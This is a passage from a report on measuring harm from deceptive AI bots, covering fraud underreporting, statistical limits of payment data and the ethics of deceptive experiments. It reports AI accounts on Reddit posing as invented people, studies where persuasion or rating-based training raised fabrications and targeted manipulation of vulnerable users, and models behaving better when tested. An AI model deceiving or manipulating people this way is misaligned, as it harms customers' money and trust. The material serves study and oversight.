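Complaint records also include many deceptions that failed. In 2025, 74% of fraud reports from Americans aged 60 and over involved no financial loss (Almazora, 2026, *Elder fraud losses hit $3B as investment scams surge 42%, FTC says*). Many of these people presumably recognized the scam in time. A rise in such reports could mean that scams are more common, or that people are better at spotting them or more willing to report them.

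### How much fraud goes unreported

The FTC has tried to estimate how much fraud its complaint records miss. In October 2026 it told Congress that people aged 60 and over had reported losing more than $3 billion to fraud in 2025, and it estimated their actual losses at between $13.3 billion and $119.5 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Older Americans lost $3 billion to fraud in 2025, FTC tells Congress*). That is about 4.4 to 40 times the reported amount. The figures cover all fraud, and Novak (2026), in *New Data Show How Much Worse Scams Are Getting*, notes that the report has no data on scams that use AI. They therefore help estimate underreporting, but not how much money people lose to AI deception.

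The FTC's *Protecting Older Consumers 2024–2025* (2025) estimates total losses in 2024 from those reported in Consumer Sentinel, a database of complaints that the FTC and other organizations receive. It divides the reported losses by an assumed reporting rate. If people report 2% of their losses, each reported dollar represents $50 in total losses.

The reporting rates come from *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, a 2020 paper by FTC economist Devesh Raval. For nine FTC cases, Raval checked whether the consumers named in the case records had complained to the FTC or to another organization that contributes to Sentinel. On average, 2.0% had complained in cases with average losses below $1,000, and 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. Unlike a survey, which depends on what people remember and are willing to admit, a company's customer list includes people who never realized that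 the company had deceived them. A separate 2021 analysis of FTC surveys, in which most frauds involved small losses, found that 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau.

The FTC applied these rates to losses reported by people of all ages in 2024:

| Size of loss | Reported | Low estimate: share reported | Low estimate: actual loss | High estimate: share reported | High estimate: actual loss |
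|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.154 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion | 2.0% | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.791 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | 100% | $11.8 billion | 6.7% | about $176 billion |
| Total | about $12.8 billion | | $31.3 billion | | $195.9 billion |

The whole difference between the two totals comes from losses of $10,000 or more. The low estimate assumes that everyone who lost that much reported it, while the high estimate assumes that only about one in 15 did. None of Raval's nine cases had an average loss that large, so he could not measure how often people report such losses. Losses of that size account for 93% of the reported money but only 13% of the people who reported a loss. According to Novak, the FTC says in the new report that underreporting, "particularly when losses are high, is not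 well understood".

For older adults alone, the same method gave estimated losses of $10.1 billion to $81.5 billion for 2024, compared with $2.4 billion in reported losses. The 2025 range presumably comes from the same calculation.

Underreporting explains only part of the gap between reported and estimated losses. Older adults accounted for 43% of the $11.8 billion in large losses, or about $5.1 billion. The low estimate assumes no underreporting of large losses, yet this amount alone is more than twice the $2.4 billion that the FTC gave as older adults' total reported losses. The $2.4 billion excludes complaints from the FBI's internet crime center and reports that didn't include the person's age. In 2025, only about 46% of fraud reports gave an age.

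Raval's reporting rates may also be unusually high, because the FTC uses complaints to choose which companies to investigate. The companies it sues have probably drawn more complaints than others, in which case the true reporting rate is lower and actual losses are larger. But the method also assumes that people who complain have lost about as much as those who don't. If the people in each group who lost the most are the most likely to complain, the loss estimates are too high.

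### Who complains, and about what

People complain more when complaining is easier, though other things matter too. The FTC describes a study by Raval and another economist, Grosz, of a redesign that made the agency's complaint website easier to use. The number of reports rose substantially, and the recorded share of older adults who reported fraud rose more than that of any other age group. Some of this increase may have come from older people who had previously complained without giving their age. The redesign changed the complaint figures without any change in the amount of fraud.

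Sometimes someone other than the victim discovers the fraud. In 2024, relatives, caretakers or others filed about 16% of the reports for people aged 80 and over. The median loss in these reports was $6,000, compared with $1,650 for all reports in that age group. Large losses may be easier for a family to notice, or these victims may have been less able to protect themselves. Victims with nobody to notice the fraud would be less likely to appear in the data, which may be a particular problem for companion apps and dating sites because they attract lonely people.

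Small losses hardly affect total reported losses. In 2025, older adults reported a median loss of about $900 but an average of about $24,000, because 6% of the loss reports accounted for 70% of the money. If a bot tricked 10,000 people into paying $60 each and 2% of them complained, their complaints would add only $12,000 to the total. A single investment scam can easily add ten times as much.

### Companies that make complaining costly

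Companies can also reduce complaints by punishing people who make them. According to Morris, CNN Money found that Ashley Madison told customers who disputed charges that it would mail records of their activity to their homes. For a man hiding an affair, or an attempt at one, this was a threat to tell his wife. One of these customers had demanded a refund because he had discovered that the women writing to him were bots. He had already blamed the company and found a way to complain, so the threat was meant to make him unwilling to go through with it.

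Threats like this also change who complains. Single men could ignore the letter, while married men had a strong reason to drop the dispute. An investigator who read only the surviving complaints might conclude that the bots mainly deceived single men, or that married men were more satisfied with the site.

The FTC alleged that Match locked customers out of services they had paid for if they disputed a charge and lost. A member with five months left on a subscription would have risked losing all five by disputing a charge. Disputes would therefore tend to come near the end of a subscription, or from people who had already given up on the site, so the number of disputes would understate how many current members were unhappy.

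A low complaint rate is hard to interpret without knowing what happens to people who complain. Investigators could ask for records of disputes that customers started and then withdrew, and for the messages the company sent them in between. If many customers withdrew right after a threat, the threats would be evidence that the company was hiding complaints. Prompt refunds can also reduce complaints to regulators, and although they are much better for customers than threats, they are just as hard to detect in public records.

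### Refunds, chargebacks and cancellations after a revelation

Refund requests and chargebacks (requests that the card issuer reverse a payment) are more useful than general complaints because each identifies a particular payment. If the problem was a deception, the time between the payment and the request also gives an upper limit on how long the customer took to discover it. A cluster of requests two days after customers first buy credits would suggest that they quickly noticed something wrong with the replies.

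Investigators should count refund requests, not just the refunds a company pays. Claude Opus 5, for example, paid very little in refunds in the vending-machine simulation, which might mean that its customers were satisfied or that it refused their requests. Investigators should also record the stated reason for each request, since people dispute charges because of stolen cards, missing deliveries or regret.

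Chargebacks cover only part of the losses. Older adults most often reported paying scammers by credit card, but bank transfers and cryptocurrency accounted for more than half of the reported losses in 2025. Almazora puts these at $1.03 billion for bank transfers and $603 million for cryptocurrency. Such payments are far harder to reverse, according to Money Talks News' *Scam Losses Topped $3 Billion for Americans 60 and Older* (2026), so a fraud can be extremely costly and produce hardly any chargebacks. Chargebacks can also miss deceptions that take years to come out, because disputes have time limits. By the time the Ashley Madison leak exposed the bots, many of the men who had paid to write to them were probably too late to dispute the charges.

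Cancellations are most informative just after customers learn the truth, because customers can't cancel over a deception they don't know about. If the deception mattered to them, many should leave or ask for a refund. The e-book experiment included a small version of this test, in which participants learned which books were sponsored and could then swap their book for $1.

The Ashley Madison leak was a much larger revelation but is hard to interpret. Morris reports that the company expected its 2016 revenue to be about 25% lower than in 2015. Some customers may have left because they learned about the bots, but others surely left because hackers had published their names. The company had also stopped using the bots to attract new customers, so revenue would probably have fallen even if nobody had minded being deceived.

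Customer records could have separated some of these causes. Imagine that investigators compare men who first paid to answer a bot with men who first paid to answer a real woman:

| Share asking for a refund or canceling | Paid to answer a bot | Paid to answer a real woman |
|---|---|---|
| Month before the leak | 5% | 4% |
| Month after the leak | 30% | 18% |
| Increase | 25 points | 14 points |

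The leak exposed the names of both groups, so fear of exposure should have affected them about equally. The extra increase of 11 points would then estimate how many men acted because they learned that a bot had drawn them in. Statisticians call this method difference-in-differences. The estimate would probably be too low, because most men who first paid to answer a real woman would have written to some bots as well.

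The comparison would also leave out customers who had already left. Christopher Russell had stopped logging in before the leak, so he had nothing left to cancel and joined a class action instead. Investigators would need to include refund requests and legal claims from former customers. A company could get cleaner results by telling a random group of current customers about the machine and offering them refunds, but it would be deliberately leaving the others deceived for longer.

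## Statistical limits of payment-based measures

Most comparisons proposed so far, such as between a labeled and an unlabeled bot, need many more people than a judge test. Few people buy on any one occasion, and those who do may spend very different amounts, so a small change in sales is hard to distinguish from chance.

### How many people a comparison needs

Researchers usually choose a sample large enough for 80% power, which means that the experiment has an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. They also accept a 5% risk of a false alarm if there is no effect. On the bell curve, these choices correspond to 0.84 and 1.96 standard errors. The two add up to 2.8, and the square of 2.8 is about 8. This gives a rule of thumb for comparing one group with a fixed number:

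people needed = 8 × variance ÷ difference²

Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around their mean. For a yes-or-no outcome with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p). When researchers compare two groups, or arms, chance affects both, so each arm needs 16 × variance ÷ difference² observations, where "difference" is the gap between the arms' means that the study aims to detect.

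- **A pass rate of 73% against 50%:** 8 × (0.5 × 0.5) ÷ 0.23² = 38, or about 40 judgments.
- **A purchase rate of 5% against 4%:** 16 × (0.045 × 0.955) ÷ 0.01² = about 6,900 people in each arm.
- **A 10% change in spending, if the standard deviation is ten times the mean:** with the mean set to 1, 16 × 10² ÷ 0.1² = 160,000 people in each arm.

The judge test needs so few judgments partly because 23 points is a very large difference. Telling 51% from 50% would take 20,000 judgments. Payment-based tests can also work with small samples when the effect is large. On the imaginary dating site described earlier, 8% of members bought credits without a label and 3.5% with one, and about 430 people in each arm would be enough to detect that difference. Weaker effects are harder to detect because halving the difference quadruples the required sample. If a bot deceives half as many customers, for example,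 the disclosure gap also halves.

### What 25 advertising experiments found

Rare purchases alone can make the standard deviation of spending about ten times the mean. If 1% of visitors buy a $60 package and the rest buy nothing, average spending is $0.60 and the standard deviation is $5.97.

The best evidence that real spending is this noisy comes from advertising. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analyzed 25 field experiments with major US retailers and brokerages. Most experiments reached millions of customers, and together they covered $2.8 million of advertising. The standard deviation of customers' spending was often ten times the mean. The median confidence interval for return on investment, which is profit as a percentage of cost, was over 100 percentage points wide. A typical campaign that seemed to break even could have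 lost half its cost or made a 50% profit. Lewis and Rao concluded that an informative experiment can easily require more than 10 million person-weeks, such as five million people followed for two weeks.

An earlier draft, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), works through a typical campaign. The ads cost 14 cents per person, and customers spent $7 on average, with a standard deviation of $75. To earn a 25% return, the ads had to raise spending by 35 cents per person. By the rule above, detecting that increase takes about 735,000 people in each arm. With only 100,000 in each arm, the experiment would fail to detect it 74% of the time, even with the more lenient one-sided test that Lewis and Rao used.

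Small ad experiments that found a significant effect would exaggerate it. With 100,000 people in each arm, an estimate has to reach about 55 cents to be significant, which is more than one and a half times the true effect. If journals or companies publish only significant results, readers will think the ads work much better than they do. Small experiments on deceptive bots would exaggerate effects in the same way.

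Later advertising trials provide somewhat better evidence. Of the 1,673 trials in *Close Enough?* (2022), 75% had at least a 50% chance of detecting a 10% increase in the outcome they measured. Raising that chance from 50% to 80% would take about twice as many people.

Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not apply to small firms or new products. A bot that talks with a customer for an hour may also have a much stronger effect than a banner ad, which *Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) compares to "a feather in a strong wind". But a cheap deceptive message can be profitable even if its effect is too small for any realistic experiment to detect. In one of Lewis and Rao's examples, an ad costs half a cent per viewer and each extra sale earns $30, so the ad breaks even with one extra sale per 6,000 viewers. If 1% of viewers would have bought anyway, detecting an effect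 that small would take almost six million people in each arm of the experiment.

### A few very large losses

Rare purchases add noise, and so can a few people who lose far more than everyone else. In 2025 about one million people complained to the FTC about imposter scams, in which criminals pretend to be a bank, a government agency or someone else the victim trusts. Quartz (2026) reports that roughly four in five had lost nothing and that the median loss among the others was $700, although some lost more than $1 million. Losses totaled $3.5 billion, according to MyChesCo's *FTC Reports Imposter Scam Losses Hit $3.5 Billion in 2025*. That averages about $17,500 per person who lost money, or 25 times the median.

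Researchers can use a measure that is less sensitive to extreme losses, but every such measure leaves out some information. Suppose three bots each deceive 1,000 customers. Everyone deceived by Bot A loses $60. With Bot B, 999 people lose $60 and one loses $200,000. Everyone deceived by Bot C loses $260. The mean loss is about $260 for both Bot B and Bot C. The median is less sensitive to extremes, but it is $60 for both Bot A and Bot B, so it doesn't reflect the $200,000 loss.

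| | Bot A | Bot B | Bot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | $60 | $260 | $260 |
| Median loss | $60 | $60 | $260 |
| Average with losses capped at $1,000 | $60 | $61 | $260 |
| Customers who lost over $10,000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Bots B and C have the same average loss, although only B ruined anyone. The median and the capped average make B look about as harmless as A. Counting losses over $10,000 identifies B but doesn't show that C took more than four times as much from each customer as A did. B's average is also unstable. If one customer in 1,000 loses $200,000, there is a 37% chance that another group of 1,000 will contain no such loss, and the average will then be $60.

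The choice of measure can affect trends too. The number of fraud reports to the FTC stayed about the same between 2023 and 2024, while reported losses rose by 25%. Counting only losses above a threshold covers most of the money but few of the victims, as the FTC's figures for losses of $10,000 or more showed.

Companies face the same problem in their own experiments. ShareChat, an Indian social media company, sells virtual currency that users give to people who stream live video. *Variance Reduction for Heavy-Tailed Monetization Metrics in Ranking Experiments via Post-Stratification* (Pokharna, Jeunen and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 40 ShareChat experiments, each with over a million users. The top 0.01% of users accounted for most of the variance in spending. When an experiment used a tenth of the site's traffic, the smallest effect it could reliably detect was about 136% of average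 spending, so spending could have doubled without producing a clear result.

Pokharna and colleagues reduced this to about 10% by adjusting for users' earlier spending and giving the biggest spenders very little weight. The adjusted measure barely responds to changes that affect only those users, and the researchers advise against using it when heavy spenders are the main interest. Heavy spenders would often be the main interest in a study of deception, since a romance bot may take most of its money from a few people.

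Leaving out or capping extreme values has a similar drawback. *Improving Sensitivity in A/B Tests* (2025) reports that removing 0.1% of subjects can drastically reduce the sample an experiment needs. But *Measuring Average Treatment Effect from Heavy-tailed Data* (2019) points out that a larger effect often produces more extreme values, so capping them can discard valid information.

### Who appears in the data

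However large the sample, payment data describe only people whom the company reached, who stayed long enough to receive an offer, and who could pay. In the payment records, someone who believed a bot's greeting but had no credit card looks the same as someone who didn't believe it.

The same bot can also get very different results from different customers. In this invented example, the gap is the share who believe the bot is human multiplied by how much that belief changes their purchases:

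| Customers | Believe it is human | Buy if they believe it | Buy if they know | Disclosure gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lonely | 80% | 20% | 10% | 8 points |
| Hurried | 90% | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| Skeptical | 20% | 12% | 2% | 2 points |

Suppose 70% of a dating site's customers are lonely, 20% are hurried and 10% are skeptical. The bot deceives 76% of them, and the gap is 5.8 points. A store's help line might have customers who are 10% lonely, 80% hurried and 10% skeptical. There the bot deceives 82%, but the gap is only 1 point. Anyone who applied the dating site's result to the store would expect a gap almost six times too large, and anyone who compared the two gaps would wrongly conclude that the bot deceived a smaller share of customers at the store.

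Results from judge tests also vary between groups of people. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, the first version of their three-party study, Jones and Bergen (2025) report separate results for their two groups of judges. LLaMa with the persona prompt won 65% of its games with people from Prolific but 45% with undergraduates. The prompts differed slightly between the groups, but the model and the persona were the same.

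In 2024, people aged 60 and over were five times as likely as younger people to report losing money to a tech support scam, according to the FTC. A study of a fake support bot on an app popular with students could therefore seriously underestimate the harm the bot would do elsewhere.

### When the measure becomes a target

So far the company has had no reason to influence the measurement. It will have one if regulators, investors or customers start to judge the company by the result. A measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to improve the number itself, a problem economists call Goodhart's law.

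Card networks such as Visa already score merchants on complaints. According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Relief, and Statutory Relief* (2023), a network might step in when a merchant has at least 100 chargebacks in a month and they make up at least 0.9% of its transactions. The FTC and Florida's attorney general alleged that Chargebacks911 helped more than 30 merchants lower this rate by running over four million tiny transactions, such as $1.95 charges, on prepaid gift cards.

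A merchant with 10,000 sales and 200 chargebacks in a month has a chargeback rate of 2%. Adding 12,300 tiny transactions lowers the rate to just below 0.9% without changing the number of customers deceived. Chargebacks911 agreed to a settlement that bars it from using such techniques to help clients avoid fraud monitoring. Finextra reports that the company paid Florida $150,000 in penalties and legal costs and said the settlement was not an admission of wrongdoing.

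A developer with a deceptive bot could improve its score in other ways without making the bot more honest:

- Refund anyone who objects before they complain to a regulator.
- Aim the bot at customers who rarely complain.
- Make the label easy to overlook, which shrinks the disclosure gap.
- Test the label on too few customers. With 1,000 people in each arm, an experiment would miss a real fall in purchases from 5% to 4% about four times in five, and the company could announce that it had found no significant difference.

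Revenue is an even worse score, because a developer under pressure to bring it down could cut prices and leave every lie in place.

Most developers will want more revenue, and training a model to increase it can make the model less honest. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained small language models to write sales pitches that simulated customers preferred. After one kind of training, simulated customers chose a Llama model's pitches over the untrained version's about 56% of the time, and people did so equally often (520 of 925 choices). The share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%. El and Zou describe this as a 14% increase, but that is only about three more pitches for the 1,024 products in the test.

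Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, found a much larger effect. They had small language models act as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey and rewarded them almost entirely for moving a simulated juror toward conviction. When the juror was hard to persuade, the average number of invented claims per trial rose from about one to more than six. Logical arguments also tended to move the juror, but the reward did not distinguish them from invented claims.

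Training can also concentrate deception on a small group of people, which makes its effect hard to detect in an average. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) found in simulations that models trained on user ratings learned to manipulate vulnerable users and behave well with everyone else, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. Suppose a sales bot did this with real customers, and the purchase rate rose from 4% to 14% among the vulnerable 2% but stayed at 4% among the rest. The overall rate would be 4.2%. Researchers would need about 157,000 people in each arm to detect the change, or about 130 if they could identify the vulnerable customers in advance and test only them.

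### What better methods can fix

Random assignment removes the bias that arises when customers differ before the experiment begins. In Lewis and Rao's example of the half-cent ad, if people who saw the ad were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect the ad needs to break even. Even a one-point difference would be 60 times as large. But random assignment does not make spending less noisy or show how the bot would perform with other customers.

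Belief checks are an inexpensive way to avoid some of this noise. A random sample of about 400 customers is enough to estimate the share who took an unlabeled bot for a person to within five percentage points. Researchers could therefore learn that a bot deceives most of its customers even when the sales data are too noisy to show any gap. They would still need payment data to find out what the deception cost, and separate questions to detect false beliefs about the product.

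Preregistration, in which researchers publish their hypothesis and method of analysis before they see the data, prevents them from choosing whichever measure gives the answer they want. Suppose a label has no effect and researchers try an average, a median, a capped average, a threshold and a complaint rate. If the five measures were independent, there would be a 23% chance that at least one showed a significant difference. The choice of cap can also make a large difference. *Scalable semiparametric inference for the means of heavy-tailed distributions* (2016) gives examples from eBay in which capped estimates could change rapidly with the cap. ShareChat avoids this problem by fixing its cutoffs before anyone sees the results. But preregistration can't make up for a sample that is too small, and it can show a company which number to improve if the company learns the measure in advance.

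Standard tasks make bots easier to compare because every bot gets the same job and the same facts. Wei and colleagues gave each trial a fixed list of evidence, so they could count fabrications. They could also penalize dishonest tactics during training, and combining these penalties with guidance on honest persuasion gave the best balance between persuasiveness and honesty.

Including the same simple program in every test also makes results from different populations easier to compare. ELIZA won 27% of its games with judges from Prolific and 18% with undergraduates, so the undergraduates were harder to fool in general. LLaMa's raw scores in the two groups differed by 19 points, but its lead over ELIZA differed by only 10 (37 points with Prolific judges and 27 with undergraduates). However, developers can train their models for a standard task, and a model that recognizes the task may behave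 better than it would with real customers.

Pooling data from many companies reduces the noise. *Multibrand geographic experiments* (2016) calculates that averaging the returns on advertising over 30 brands makes the standard error about 5.5 times smaller than for a single brand. Thirty companies could together provide 160,000 people per arm if each contributed about 5,300 per arm. But pooling gives only an average, so one company with a very deceptive bot could go unnoticed among 29 honest ones. The companies with the most to hide would have the least reason to take part, so a regulator would probably have to compel them to provide data.

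## Ethics of testing deception with real money

If researchers warn customers that a seller may be a machine, the customers start judging whether it is one. In the week-long texting study, most participants recognized the AI only after learning that one partner was a machine, so a warning on the first day would probably have ruined the measurement. Without a warning, customers may spend money they would have kept, confide in a program they think is a person, or stop trusting the place where they were deceived. A larger sample makes these risks worse because it means deceiving more people.

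### When research codes allow deception

The American Psychological Association's Ethics Code allows a deceptive study only if its likely value justifies the deception and no effective alternative is feasible. Psychologists may not deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, and no later than the end of data collection, and let participants withdraw their data. The association is revising the code, and public comment closed in March 2025, according to its *Ethics Committee Presents*.

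HHS's *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) is the health department's version of the Common Rule, the main US rules for research on people. Under it, a review board can waive informed consent if a study poses no more than minimal risk, could not practicably be done without the waiver, and will not harm participants' rights and welfare. Researchers may use identifiable information only if the study needs it, and must tell participants more afterward when appropriate.

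Minimal risk means that the likelihood and size of the expected harm are no greater than in daily life or routine examinations. This standard is awkward for research on fraud. Gressel and colleagues explain that the ethics board for the week-long study accepted its risks as no greater than those of everyday messaging, where people can't be sure who is writing. That is reasonable when the worst outcome is a harmless app on someone's phone. But if a board applied the same reasoning to a study of a sales bot, the study would become easier to approve as deceptive bots became more common, even though a customer who lost $60 would be just as badly off.

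The Common Rule exempts some brief, harmless experiments with adults who agree to take part. One of its examples is asking people to divide "a nominal amount of received cash" between themselves and someone else, which is close to the £1 donation experiment. The exemption covers deception only if participants agree in advance that researchers may mislead them or keep them unaware of the study's nature or purpose. An experiment on customers who don't know they are taking part would therefore need a waiver of consent.

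### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

In 2025 an experiment on Reddit became the best-known test of these principles. On the forum r/changemyview, which has nearly four million users, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-powered accounts to reply to 1,061 posts without disclosing that AI wrote the replies.

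*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' summary, describes a system that randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. For generic replies, the models received only the post. For personalized ones, they also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's last 100 posts and comments. The remaining replies came from a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. The system wrote 16 drafts, another model chose the best, and an account posted it after at least ten minutes.

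| Type of reply | Share that earned a delta | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Personalized | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | 17% | 12–23% |
| Trained on successful comments | 9% | 5–14% |
| Other users' comments | 3% | 2–3% |

The comparison with other users is weaker than it looks because the researchers did not randomly assign posts to human or AI replies. They also left out 583 deleted posts, more than half of the total. If people who disliked the replies were more likely to delete their posts, the AI would look more persuasive than it was.

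The summary adds that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but this is a poor substitute for asking them what they believed. The forum's moderators had to explain in *META* (CMV Mod Team, 2025) that Rule 3 did not stop people from discussing fake AI accounts in that thread, so users may have kept earlier suspicions to themselves. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for breaking its terms of service.

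The AI accounts concealed that they were machines and made false claims about their identities and personal experiences. One claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape, and others posed as a trauma counselor and as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The instructions for inferring users' personal details also falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

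### How the moderators, the university and the researchers responded

The researchers told the moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum on April 26. The moderators said they would have refused permission if anyone had asked. They filed an ethics complaint and asked the university for an apology and help preventing publication. They also objected that the researchers had switched from the values-based arguments in their original plan to personalized ones without consulting the ethics commission.

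The commission replied that it had investigated and that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. But it considered the risks minimal and the findings important, and thought suppressing the findings would be disproportionate. Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands.

The summary stated that the university's ethics committee had approved the study, but the university told 404 Media that the committee had called it "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules. This advice was not legally binding. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports that the university later said the lead researcher had left before the study began and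 that responsibility lay with the researchers, which would mean that nobody with the power to stop the experiment was overseeing it.

The researchers first defended the study as important enough to justify breaking the forum's rules, then apologized and decided not to publish. One of them said the team had received dozens of death threats, according to The Atlantic's "The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen" (2025).

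### Does realism justify secrecy?

The researchers argued that "an unaware setting was necessary" because people who run malicious bots don't announce them. Participants in ordinary online experiments know someone is watching and paying them, so they may behave differently. Misinformation researchers Gillian Murphy and Ciara Greene have also argued that some research in their field would be impossible without deception, Swissinfo notes. But they think participants should know they are in a study and agree to the use of their data.

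The week-long study shows that researchers can hide an AI from participants while telling them they are in an experiment. Participants agreed to take part in research on how people form relationships online, and the AI still deceived nearly all of them. The study lost some realism, since people may trust a stranger more when a university has introduced them.

Realism also doesn't explain the invented biographies. A researcher can test whether an unlabeled AI argues well without having it claim to be a rape survivor. To learn whether such stories persuade people, the researchers would have had to assign them at random, and the summary describes no such comparison. The experiment also didn't include labeled AI accounts, so it could not show how much the concealment mattered. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI, so the moderators might have accepted labeled accounts.

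The moderators' likely refusal is not a good reason for secrecy either. Asking for consent can make a study impracticable because knowing about it would change how people behave. But if researchers could also waive consent because people would say no, the consent requirement would protect only those who would have agreed anyway. The moderators told Retraction Watch that they were happy to help researchers who approached them beforehand (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025).

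Similar evidence was available from other sources. OpenAI had tested its models' persuasiveness on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without posting anything. The philosopher Christian Tarsney told The Atlantic that the general finding agreed with laboratory experiments. Nobody could have been sure of that in advance, and a field result that contradicted those experiments would have been valuable, but that value has to be weighed against harm to people who never saw the AI comments. Sarah Gilbert, a Cornell researcher, asked whether the forum's members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. In a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, she, Michael Zimmer and Nathan Matias supported experiments in the public interest but called this one unethical.

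The need for realism can justify briefly concealing which partner is a machine, but it is a much weaker argument for profiling people without permission, inventing traumas or breaking a community's rules.

### Tests that companies run on their customers

Companies such as ShareChat run far larger experiments, called A/B tests, in which they show different customers different versions of a product and compare the results. The Common Rule covers only research that a US federal agency conducts, supports or regulates, and it defines research as work meant to produce generalizable knowledge. A shop that only wants to know which greeting sells more meets neither condition, so no review board has to approve its test, though consumer law still prohibits deceptive practices.

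In the best-known commercial example, Facebook altered users' news feeds for a week in 2012 to see whether more positive or negative posts would change what they wrote. The effect was small, but the experiment drew wide criticism in 2014, and Facebook later admitted it had gone about the study the wrong way. Casey Fiesler, who studies online communities at the University of Colorado, thought the Zurich experiment felt "a lot more personal" to the people involved. Facebook had changed which of their friends' posts people saw, while in the Zurich experiment, invented people talked to them.

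Such tests are objectionable when they add deception, not because they assign customers at random. Suppose a shop's unlabeled bot serves 100,000 customers a month and 60% of them think it is human. If the shop labels the bot for a random half of its customers, and everyone reads the label, the number deceived falls from 60,000 to 30,000. It would be odd to object to this test but not to the shop's usual practice. But if the shop has always labeled its bot, removing the label for a random half of its customers is objectionable because it deceives 30,000 people who would otherwise have known it was a bot.

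When universities face strict rules and companies face none, companies learn the most about deception and can keep the results to themselves. This is a good reason to require review of risky commercial tests, or publication of their results, but not to exempt academics from the rules, since losing $60 harms a customer equally whether a university or a company designed the experiment.

### Leaked and compelled records

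Analyzing existing records doesn't deceive anyone new. Ashley Madison's male users had already paid by the time Newitz counted the site's bots. But the analysis can still hurt people named in the records, because the records contain private information they gave the company, which hackers then stole.

The Common Rule does not settle whether researchers may use stolen data that someone has posted online. It exempts research that reuses identifiable private information if the information is "publicly available", and its wording doesn't exclude stolen files. It also defines private information to include what people provided for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect to stay private, and a profile on a dating site for affairs fits that definition closely. A study could qualify for the exemption and still reveal that someone had an affair.

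A separate exemption is a better guide. It covers researchers who record information in a form that does not readily identify anyone and who do not contact people or try to identify them. The chart of Canadian revenue with and without bots easily meets this standard because it contains only monthly totals. The proposed comparison of refund requests before and after the leak has to link each man's first purchase to what he did later, so it would meet the standard only if someone first removed the names.

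Records that a regulator obtains by legal order avoid the problem of theft, and the regulator can publish totals, as the FTC did for Match's subscriptions. The customers still have not agreed to the analysis, but they benefit if it leads to refunds or better disclosure.

Studying records can cause distress even if they were always public. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes researchers who, after extensive complaints, retracted a paper based on Reddit posts. It also cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9% of studies using Reddit data mentioned a review board or something similar.

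### Safer designs and what they lose

The simplest protection is to give participants the money they spend. The donation experiments did this, so nobody could end up poorer. But people have less reason to be careful with this money than with their own.

Participants can also consent in advance to deception without learning what it will be. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* encourages researchers to consider asking for this consent where appropriate. But people who expect to be misled look for the trick. Researchers could weaken this effect by recruiting a panel for a year of ordinary online tasks, only one of which involves an undisclosed AI. By the eighth month, most members will probably have stopped looking for the trick. The panel would still exclude people who refuse to be deceived, and they may be the ones who would mind most.

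With automatic refunds, customers spend their own money and get it back afterward. This removes most of the financial harm, though a customer with little in the bank could miss a bill payment while waiting for the refund. But if everyone gets the money back, the refund doesn't show who regretted the purchase. To find that out, researchers would have to give customers a choice, as the e-book experiment did.

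If a company already uses an unlabeled bot lawfully, researchers can randomly add a label for some customers. This adds no deception and measures the disclosure gap with real purchases. But the company has to cooperate, and disclosure laws are making unlabeled bots illegal in more places. Researchers should also decide in advance when to stop, because once the results show that customers buy much less when they know about the bot, keeping the rest uninformed is hard to defend.

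### A proposal: reveal the machine and offer a refund

Researchers could combine several of these protections in one study. Suppose an online school already sells a $60 language course through a chat window, where customers get either a staff member or an unlabeled bot, and local law allows this. The researchers would randomly assign each customer to one or the other and give both sellers the same facts and prices.

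As soon as a customer has paid, the school uses a short survey to ask who they think they were chatting with. Asking earlier could make them suspicious, and asking after they learn who the seller was would let them deny having been fooled. The school then tells the customer who the seller was and offers a full refund that takes one click and requires no explanation. Customers served by staff get the same message, except that it names a person.

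Customers served by staff are needed for comparison because some people will accept any offer of their money back. But they are not enough. The bot may have talked less interested people into buying, and they would ask for more refunds even if they didn't care that it was a bot. Another group of the bot's customers should therefore receive the refund offer at once but learn about the bot a week later, with a second chance to get their money back. The results might look like this:

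| Seller | What the message contains | Buyers | Refund requests in the first week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Seller's identity and refund offer | 1,000 | 50 (5%) |
| Bot | Seller's identity and refund offer | 1,000 | 120 (12%) |
| Bot | Refund offer only | 1,000 | 70 (7%) |

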